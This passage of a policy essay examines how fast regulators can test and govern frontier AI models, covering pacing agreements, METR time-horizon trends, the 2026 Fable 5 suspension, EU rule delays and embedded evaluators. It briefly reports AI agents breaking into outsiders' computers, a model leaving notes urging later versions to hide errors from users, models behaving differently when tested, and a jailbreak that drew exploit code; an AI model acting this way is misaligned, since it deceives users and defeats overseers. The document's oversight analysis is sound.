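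Abiri's case is stronger against the remaining premise, that getting there first without safeguards makes a country more secure. He argues that weak oversight spreads the means for cyberattacks and disinformation now, for biological weapons later, and eventually for systems nobody controls. A country's own models can hurt it, as happened in 2026 when two American companies' agents broke into outsiders' computers. But the premise is false only if a country's own haste is more dangerous than a rival's lead. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to be final, as Bessent does, will accept a good deal of risk to prevent it. Abiri gives reasons to doubt that any victory would be final, and the evidence probably doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

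Neither work shows that a country can slow development a lot on its own without any downside. Together they make a decent case for small, early steps, and events in the summer of 2026 support it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their incidents, and both are still at the frontier.

### When slowing down together is illegal

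Companies could escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to slow down at the same time. In early September, legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier companies to do this by immediately setting up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Antitrust law exists to stop roughly this kind of agreement between competitors. If rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money, whatever the motive. Miller (2026) explains in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let frontier companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

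On 18 September, within a week of his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. Several executives praising the same essay is thin evidence of a deal, particularly when none of them promised to slow his company. But a suit like this gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown at all.

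Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Anthropic therefore has an obvious interest in every company keeping its current position.

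All of this is a reason to have a public regulator set the pace. Companies that obey the same law don't need to make agreements with one another, so the antitrust problem largely goes away, and an official with no shares in Anthropic can decide how long to wait. Amodei himself writes that regulation covering all American frontier companies would be the most effective way to slow down. A standards body like the one Hassabis proposes might also coordinate a slowdown, but it would face much of the same suspicion as long as the industry funds it and membership is voluntary. Charlie Bullock doubts that Anthropic will support a strong law, since the only federal bill it has promoted so far did little of what Amodei's essays recommend.

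### Telling whether anyone has slowed down

Limiting the speed of AI development requires a way to measure it. Amodei's model for such a limit is SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles but can't measure self-improvement because, as Koonin said, nobody can tell from outside a data centre what it is being used for. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because they couldn't detect underground tests from a distance. If governments agreed only to limits they could verify from a distance, they could agree to very few on AI development.

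Inspectors inside a company can see more than satellites can. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to admit each other's inspectors to their missile bases. Amodei calls his embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have already given evaluators somewhat less than full employee-like access, because the companies also have trade secrets to protect.

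A company's promise to wait before using a new model to develop another is much easier to verify than a promise to limit its "rate of progress", which has no agreed unit. To check the waiting period, an inspector needs the date the company finished training the model and the date its researchers first used it to develop another. Access logs and code records should contain both dates, provided the inspector knows that the model exists.

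The difficult cases would be about classification. A company might describe a new model as a minor update that doesn't advance the frontier, so that no wait applies, or put the model to work under the exemption for safety research. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and better at research. To enforce even a simple 90-day wait, a regulator would need staff who understand a company's experiments well enough to classify them.

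## Whether reviews and rules can be finished in time

Supporters of a slowdown want to give regulators more time. How much they need depends on how fast models improve and how long it takes to test a model, act on the result and, when necessary, change the law.

### How fast the models improve

The best-known measure of how fast AI is advancing is the "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model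 with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that AI models' time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models had since reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

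At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. The table applies this formula to some periods in current proposals.

| Time taken | Example | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's own wait before it uses a new model to build others | 9% |
| 30 days | A review under the American AI Security Act | 21% |
| 60 days | The same review with its extension | 46% |
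| 90 days | The longer waiting period in Amodei's November plan | 77% |
| 1 year | A yearly revision of an agency's criteria | about tenfold |
| 2 years | A fairly quick law, or the wait for the first report under the FRONTIER Act | about a hundredfold |

During those 30 days, the best model that developers could build improves, while the model under review stays the same. A month's review therefore gives a regulator a slightly dated picture of the frontier, but a law that takes two years to pass may apply to models very different from those lawmakers had in mind. A hundredfold increase from 27 hours would be 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time human work.

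The one-month figure is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. If the doubling time were off by 10% in either direction, the horizon would grow by 19% to 23% during a 30-day review, and 67-fold to 170-fold over two years. Over the six years to early 2025, the horizon doubled only about every seven months. If growth returned to that rate, the two-year increase would be elevenfold.

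Nobody knows whether the current rate will last. METR spent much of autumn 2026 inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that forecast. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, the pace depends partly on how long investors keep paying for it.

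### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. They have clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually mark, whereas most work is messier. METR also warns that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a newcomer, rather than for someone who already knows the project.

The November update added tasks that require more judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. To keep up, regulators could use AI to run existing tests faster, but for now they need people to design new ones.

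Naam goes further, arguing that the chart badly misleads anyone who wants to know what AI can do in real research. Using figures from inside the companies, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than one would predict from the chart.

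OpenAI's own figures suggest slower progress than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. In October they also completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a higher share than they had managed on tasks half as long seven months earlier. At that modest level of reliability, the length of task they could manage had more than doubled, whereas at METR's rate it would have almost quadrupled. Naam has a good case that the chart overstates how much work AI can be trusted with, but even at the slower rate, the technology changes a great deal within a year.

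Slower progress in everyday work doesn't necessarily give a regulator more time to deal with the gravest dangers. A company wants an agent that succeeds nearly every time, but a hacker who can keep retrying may need it to succeed only once. The time horizon also doesn't measure how much a model knows about biology or whether it deceives its users, so a model could become dangerous in one of these ways without much change in its time horizon. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed another measure of the pace, based on how accurately its models predict text at the end of pretraining. That would show how quickly the underlying models improve, but it would also be little help in tracking any particular danger.

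### What fits into 30 days

A competent evaluator could probably test a model within a 30-day review. METR says its own tests usually take at least one to two weeks. Its staff first connect the model to their systems, learn how it behaves and choose the software that lets it use tools. They then run about 1,000 attempts at the tasks, which in theory takes a day, but the equipment often breaks or a task needs fixing. Language models and people look for attempts in which the model cheated, and several reviewers check the suspicious ones.

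A deeper examination would take longer than 30 days. METR worked at Anthropic for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. It studied training data, computing use and results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. At METR's estimated rate, the time horizon would have grown by about 64% during those 78 days. But the assessment covered the whole company, so the release of another model didn't make it worthless. This is one of the better arguments for the continuous supervision that Bennett and Wills want. Officials could do the slow work between releases and use the 30 days only for what is new in the latest model.

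New releases come quickly enough to make this necessary. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic introduced at least five notable models: Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5, which it also sold in a more restricted form as Fable 5. OpenAI introduced at least four: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Together that is at least nine models in 26 weeks, or about one every three weeks. If each had received a 30-day review, reviewers would have been working on an average of one and a half models at any time. With five companies releasing at the same rate, the average would be almost four.

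This is a lot of work, but enough reviewers could finish it in time. METR had limited capacity and by May 2026 had published no time horizon for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or xAI's Grok 4.3.

Evaluators also need time to replace tests that have become too easy for models. On 8 May METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It published results from a harder set on 20 November, more than six months later. At the growth rate METR estimated, the time horizon more than tripled in between. A regulator that started writing harder tests only after the old ones had stopped working would spend much of its time without a good measure of the best models.

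Even keeping a description of frontier AI up to date is difficult. The first *International AI Safety Report*, backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explain that by October the report's leaders thought a yearly report was too slow and published an update. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had risen from about 10% to 25% since the start of that year. Publishing smaller updates between full reports is a sensible response, and a regulator could update its testing guidance in the same way.

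### A voluntary 30 days

The United States adopted a voluntary 30-day period in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told several departments to design, within 60 days, a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government early access to certain models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to attack or defend computer systems.

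A draft in May allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump called off the first signing, saying he didn't want the government to slow innovation. Shortening the review from 90 days to 30 means that the time horizon grows by 21% during the review instead of 77%. Thirty days is enough for a standard set of tests but not for an examination like METR's at Anthropic.

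The 30 days come before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public release may come later, and if the partners have the model to themselves for a few weeks first, the government gets that time as well. However, the order covers only hacking abilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing biological viruses would not qualify on that ground. A developer could also decline to take part.

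The White House says it completed its framework for testing AI models by the deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The White House still had not published the document in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", but neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or say who took part.

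Sixty days is very little time to produce a set of rules, and the secrecy makes it hard to tell how good the rules are. Outsiders also can't see whether reviewers finish in 30 days, or what they leave out when time is short. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test could help developers train for it and attackers learn from it. The government could still publish how many models it had reviewed and how long each review took.

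A more careful process would also take more time. The NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres. The paper says the extra time and money would be manageable because these centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. That is probably right if the assessors work alongside the NSA, but 30 days may be too short if they start only after the NSA has finished.

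### Three weeks in June

The government had meanwhile shown that it could act much faster than any of these proposals require. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. The company received the letter imposing the export controls at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The controls took effect immediately and led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone.

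Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's older models and some competitors' models could do the same. Anthropic is defending its own product, but its account is specific enough for others to check.

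Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, and the Commerce Department's testing centre tested it. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable came back the next day. The new filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

The US government treated GPT-5.6 more gently. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model's release before it happened, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes as a first for the government. The limited preview began on 26 June, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). About 20 companies got access, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).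 Officials had already been getting previews of the model for a month.

The Commerce Department's testers continued their work during the preview, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the launch, but a White House official denied this and said no such permission was required. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its restrictions as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The government had about six weeks with the model from the first previews to the launch.

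In these cases, officials stopped two models three days after their release and held back another before it came out. They then settled both cases in less than three weeks. This makes it hard to argue that governments are simply too slow, though whether a president should regulate companies by private pressure is a separate question.

In Anthropic's case, however, the government saved time by deciding before it had finished evaluating. Many emergency powers work this way. An inspector who smells gas closes the building first and looks for the leak afterwards. That makes sense when waiting could be disastrous and a mistaken closure is easy to reverse. If Anthropic's account is right, hundreds of millions of people lost a product over a weakness that was of little use to attackers. The more often officials act on such weak evidence, the less patience companies and courts will have with them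 when officials find a more serious problem.

The problem was also easy to fix, because Anthropic could add a filter without retraining the model. If the testers had found that the model itself was deceiving them, 18 days might not have been enough to understand why, let alone correct it.

No amount of testing before Fable's release would have removed the need to respond quickly afterwards. In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently make a model impossible to trick. A regulator that puts all its effort into approving releases will therefore miss some of what users discover later.

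### Rules that take years

Writing rules is much slower, as the EU's AI Act shows. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024, but enforcement of its duties on general-purpose models began more than five years after the proposal. Companies whose models were already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Meanwhile, by Naam's account of METR's data, the length of task that the best model could complete 80% of the time rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026.

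The last two years of that time were mostly a waiting period that legislators deliberately wrote into the law so that companies could prepare and the Commission could hire staff. This is a normal accommodation for a slow-moving industry, but in frontier AI, two years is long enough for the models that companies prepared for to become obsolete. A legislature that wanted to reduce rule delay could therefore start by shortening the waiting periods, which would be easier than speeding up the political negotiations.

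Technical standards add another delay. A law may require an AI system to be accurate or secure, but companies want a standard that sets out how to show that it is. European standards commonly take four to five years to write. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for a set on AI, with a 2025 deadline, which they missed. If the time horizon kept doubling at its current rate, it would grow more than ten-thousandfold in four years. That figure is not a forecast, but it suggests that nobody can sensibly write a detailed standard for frontier models on that timetable.

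The missing standards then delayed the law. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, moves the duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. It moves the duties on AI built into regulated products, such as machinery and lifts, from August 2027 to August 2028. These duties apply to uses of AI and not to frontier models as such. Still, the episode shows that relying on detailed standards to fix a vague law can delay the law.

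The EU found a quicker way for general-purpose models. Independent experts, with comments from companies and others, wrote a code of practice in about ten months and published it in July 2025. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act, or explain how it complies by other means. Because the general duties are in the Act and the methods are in the code, the EU can revise the methods without amending the Act. Ten months is much shorter than five years, but the time horizon still doubles nearly three times in that period.

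The American order took 60 days to produce a framework, so an executive can write rules faster than a legislature. It can also abandon them faster, as Trump did with Biden's order in January 2025. A company has little reason to build a costly safety process around a rule that may not survive the next election. Laws are slow partly because many people have to agree to them, but that agreement also makes them last. This is a reason to keep the powers and duties in a statute, even if an executive body can amend the details.

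### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA, which oversees medical devices as well as drugs, has found a way to avoid reviewing every update. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device has to apply again. This works poorly for AI devices, because their makers can improve them frequently by training them on new data. The agency therefore lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device.

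The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. For example, a company whose software detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from more types of scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the score the new version has to reach. If the FDA approves the plan and the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. If the new version fails, or if the company wants to make a change the plan doesn't cover, such as having the software detect tumours, the normal rules apply.

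A frontier regulator could borrow this idea to answer Khoury's question about which updates need approval. A developer and a regulator might agree that a faster or cheaper version of a model can be released at once if it scores no higher than its predecessor on tests of dangerous abilities and refuses at least as many harmful requests. Officials would then have more time for really new models. The developer would also know in advance what would trigger a review, which nobody at Anthropic knew in June.

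The comparison has limits. A stroke detector has one purpose, and its maker can predict fairly well what a change will do. Developers of general-purpose models are often surprised by what a new model can do, and no plan can cover an ability that nobody expected. Such plans would therefore work better for the many small updates than for the few large ones. Even for small updates, they would work only if the agreed tests measured the right things.

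The FDA also took years to introduce these plans. It described the idea in a discussion paper in 2019, Congress gave it clear authority in December 2022, and the final guidance on AI devices followed in December 2024. The plans remove a great deal of delay once they exist, but a government that wants them for frontier AI should start writing the rules before the first backlog of updates builds up.

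### Seeing a problem and acting late

More access and better tests will not help if officials hesitate to use what they learn. The best-documented case of such hesitation is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, on which the Federal Reserve published its own review in April 2023. The bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion. It put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

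In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, supervisors noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They were planning to lower its rating for this risk when the bank failed. They had also spent months preparing an agreement to make the bank improve its risk management, but never finished it. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

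The review blamed the bank's managers first. It also concluded that supervisors had not understood how serious the bank's weaknesses were and, when they did identify problems, had not made sure the bank fixed them quickly enough. Supervisory staff described pressure in the preceding years to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. The bank had also grown quickly into a category with stricter supervision, and the change of supervisory teams caused further delay.

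This seriously weakens the case for supervising AI companies. The supervisors had the legal powers and access that Bennett and Wills want for AI, in an industry they had watched for generations, and they still took years over a danger described in textbooks. An AI supervisor would have less settled knowledge to draw on and would face companies at least as confident that nothing was wrong. The AI Act could produce a similar delay, since the Commission can continue its "structured dialogue" with a company for as long as it likes.

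One remedy is to decide in advance what officials must do when they see a particular warning sign. American banking law has worked partly this way since 1991. When a bank's capital falls below set levels, regulators must restrict the bank, so they have less freedom to wait and hope it recovers. This did not save Silicon Valley Bank, whose official capital looked healthy until just before it failed. The rules had let the bank leave most of the losses on its bonds out of the calculation.

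A trigger for AI could fail in the same way if a model passed the chosen test but was dangerous for some other reason. It would be better to combine triggers with deadlines for human judgement. For instance, a rule could require a supervisor who reported a serious concern to order a remedy within 14 days or explain in writing why not. Officials could still decide that a concern was unfounded, but they could no longer leave it open for two years.

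### What would settle the question of time

An experiment could resolve much of the dispute about evaluation delay. Two equally skilled teams would test the same model, one for ten days and the other for 90. If the 90-day team found little that the ten-day team had missed, a 30-day limit would be generous. If serious problems kept appearing in the third month, regulators would need either more time before release or officials already working inside the company. A reliable answer would require repeating the test on several models, since one team might get lucky.

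Governments could learn how long regulatory decisions take from records they should be keeping anyway. For each case, a regulator would record when it got access to the model, when its staff first raised a concern, when it made a decision and when the developer complied. A few years of such records would show whether the speed of June 2026 was typical or depended on unusual attention from the White House. Until there are enough real cases, regulators could hold drills in which a developer reports a fictional escape by an AI agent and officials have until the end of the day to decide how to respond.

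Rule delay, the time between discovering that a test or threshold no longer works and the date its replacement applies, will take the longest to judge. The FRONTIER Act's yearly reviews and the quarterly revisions that Hassabis proposes would produce very different delays if anyone adopted them. If a regulator that could change its own tests still needed a year to do so, the sceptics would be right that the problem is more fundamental than slow legislatures.

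## Whether a regulator can see what developers know

Officials can begin a 30-day review only once they know a model exists, and they usually learn this from the developer. The developer also knows how it trained the model, what went wrong in testing and what its own staff use the model for. Economists call this kind of advantage information asymmetry.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can hold back a model and has formally asked for a delay twice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's non-profit parent, says that these requests came out at a trial and that outsiders still lack details of when and why the committee made them. Any regulator would want to know that a company's own safety committee had asked for a delay.

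Companies don't know everything about their own models either, so part of the notice delay can pass before they have anything to report.

### What each kind of access reveals

An ordinary customer account gives a regulator the most limited access to a model. Officials can open one without permission and test the model without the company knowing. They can measure how well it writes programs or answers questions about viruses. They can also check whether its safeguards stop a dangerous request, but they can't tell what the model would do if somebody got past them.

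Some evaluators therefore get a model with its safeguards lowered. According to OpenAI (2026), when UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the model's underlying ability. The result is a fair guide to what someone could do with the model if they stole it or kept trying until they got past its filters. Early access also helps. OpenAI has supported outside testing of unfinished versions of its models since GPT-4.

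Models sometimes behave differently when they can tell somebody is testing them, which makes logs valuable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found, while training GPT-5.6 Sol, that the model had begun leaving instructions for later versions of itself, advising them to hide errors from users. An outsider with a customer account would have had little chance of discovering this. The reasoning that models write out before they answer can be just as revealing if it reflects what the model is really doing.

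Internal documents and interviews show why a company thinks a model is safe. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees so it could review a risk report. The reviews since then are the best evidence of how much such access matters. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, and METR considered the survey too small and too loosely worded to prove much.

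METR saw far more data in the autumn, and this time could check the facts as well as the argument. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Although Anthropic had published a good deal, a regulator with only the public report would have had a less accurate picture than METR of how fast the company was moving.

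The deepest access is to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. An evaluator who has them can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, study its internal workings and run tests that the developer never sees. However, the weights contain no record of how employees use the model, and every extra copy gives thieves another target. An official worried about internal use would probably learn more from reading a month of logs on the company's own machines.

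### Models that stay inside the company

When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers and journalists test it, and competitors look for its weaknesses. A model used only inside the company gets none of this outside scrutiny. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies this as the main reason internal deployment is so hard to oversee. Companies often give employees versions that comply with any request, and let those versions read private code or start training runs. In 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said AI was writing about 90% of the company's code, so a great deal of important work already happens where outsiders can't see it.

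Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026. (SB 53 is a transparency law that California passed in 2025.)

Their most important argument is that a regulator may need information from a company to show that it has the power to demand that information. Officials must first establish that the law covers the company, which depends on how much computing power it used to train a model, what the model can do and whether anyone is using it. For an internal model, only the company knows these things.

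The federal bill would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but officials can't send a request to a company they don't know about. The bill would also bar a developer that hadn't complied from releasing its system, but this has no effect if the developer never plans to release it. A company could use a powerful model internally for years, in breach of the law, until an employee spoke up or the company decided to release it.

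This is a serious problem with developers that nobody has heard of, but less so with the five major American developers, because officials know whom to ask. Officials may not know which models those companies have, but they can ask without naming one. A regulator could ask each company every month what its most capable system is, released or not, and what its staff use it for.

A law can also require companies to come forward. New York's law requires large frontier developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. The European Commission requires developers to notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. The European requirement is more useful because a register of companies doesn't reveal what systems those companies run. California had no register or equivalent when Kwon and Casper wrote.

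Even when officials know that a model exists, they may not be able to tell when their powers begin. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require an assessment before a company uses a frontier model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. Kwon and Casper suggest that lawmakers could count the computing power spent on running the model. A company could hardly dispute the total, so it would work reasonably well as a prompt for officials to look more closely. It would be a poor measure of risk, however, because heavy use may be harmless and light use dangerous.

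Internal models also change without a release to prompt a new review. Suppose a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it or connects it to new tools almost every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company may have judged each change too small to report. California and New York both require confidential quarterly summaries of internal risks, which would at least limit how long such changes could go unreported.

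But the summaries don't have to include test data, so officials must largely take a company's word for them. Officials should be uneasy about this, given how METR's view of Anthropic changed when it saw the private data. California and New York could fix this part of the problem with fairly little effort by requiring companies to attach their test results.

European officials face a similar limit. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers most internal use, because it applies when a company puts a system into service for its own use. Nobody had tested this reading. The code of practice requires a detailed report on a model only when the developer places it on the market. If the developer uses a model only internally, officials mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety process.

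### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Office has more power to compel disclosure than any other public body that deals with frontier AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Office can request the documentation that the EU AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. Article 92 also lets it evaluate the model itself. The Digital Omnibus delays parts of the Act, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that it doesn't directly affect these powers.

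The Commission made its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, about security at AI laboratories. Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, points out that such a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Like the letters about missing training-data summaries, the requests were a good use of the Commission's powers, because officials knew what the law required and could ask for the missing evidence.

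The power is harder to use for discovering something unexpected. The European Commission says its AI Office has been receiving information and holding technical discussions with developers since 2025, and calls these talks its "first tool of choice". Officials probably learned a lot from them about how the companies manage risk. But if Benifei is right, the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Developers can answer every question officials ask and still not mention an important event.

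### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two companies let private evaluators see things that most governments have no right to see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

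Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. Anthropic is also creating more limited forms of access. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, is on the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish.

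OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

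The table compares three of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to agreed questions, and approved employees | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, with reasoning records, transcripts and safety documents |
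| What the company can keep out of the report | Narrowly defined passages, with no veto over findings | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | It can publicly question a redaction | It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | It can list the requests that OpenAI refused and explain how this affected its work |

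OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure periods, which let the company ask for a delay before publication. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Critics noted that these terms fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's access. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI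 safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI is right about the standards, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes the same point.

Both agreements give outsiders more than they usually had before. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness, because the public has no other way to learn about those models. A government might not learn of an alarming finding about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce will give its full report to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

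### Who gets to read the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its November assessment of the company. That assessment was separate from the work of METR's embedded team. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was speeding the company up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

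That is a plausible reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not a good reason to keep it from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. A law on embedded evaluators could require that their full reports go to the government as well as the developer, as the FRONTIER Act would for verifiers' reports. The public would see only the redacted version.

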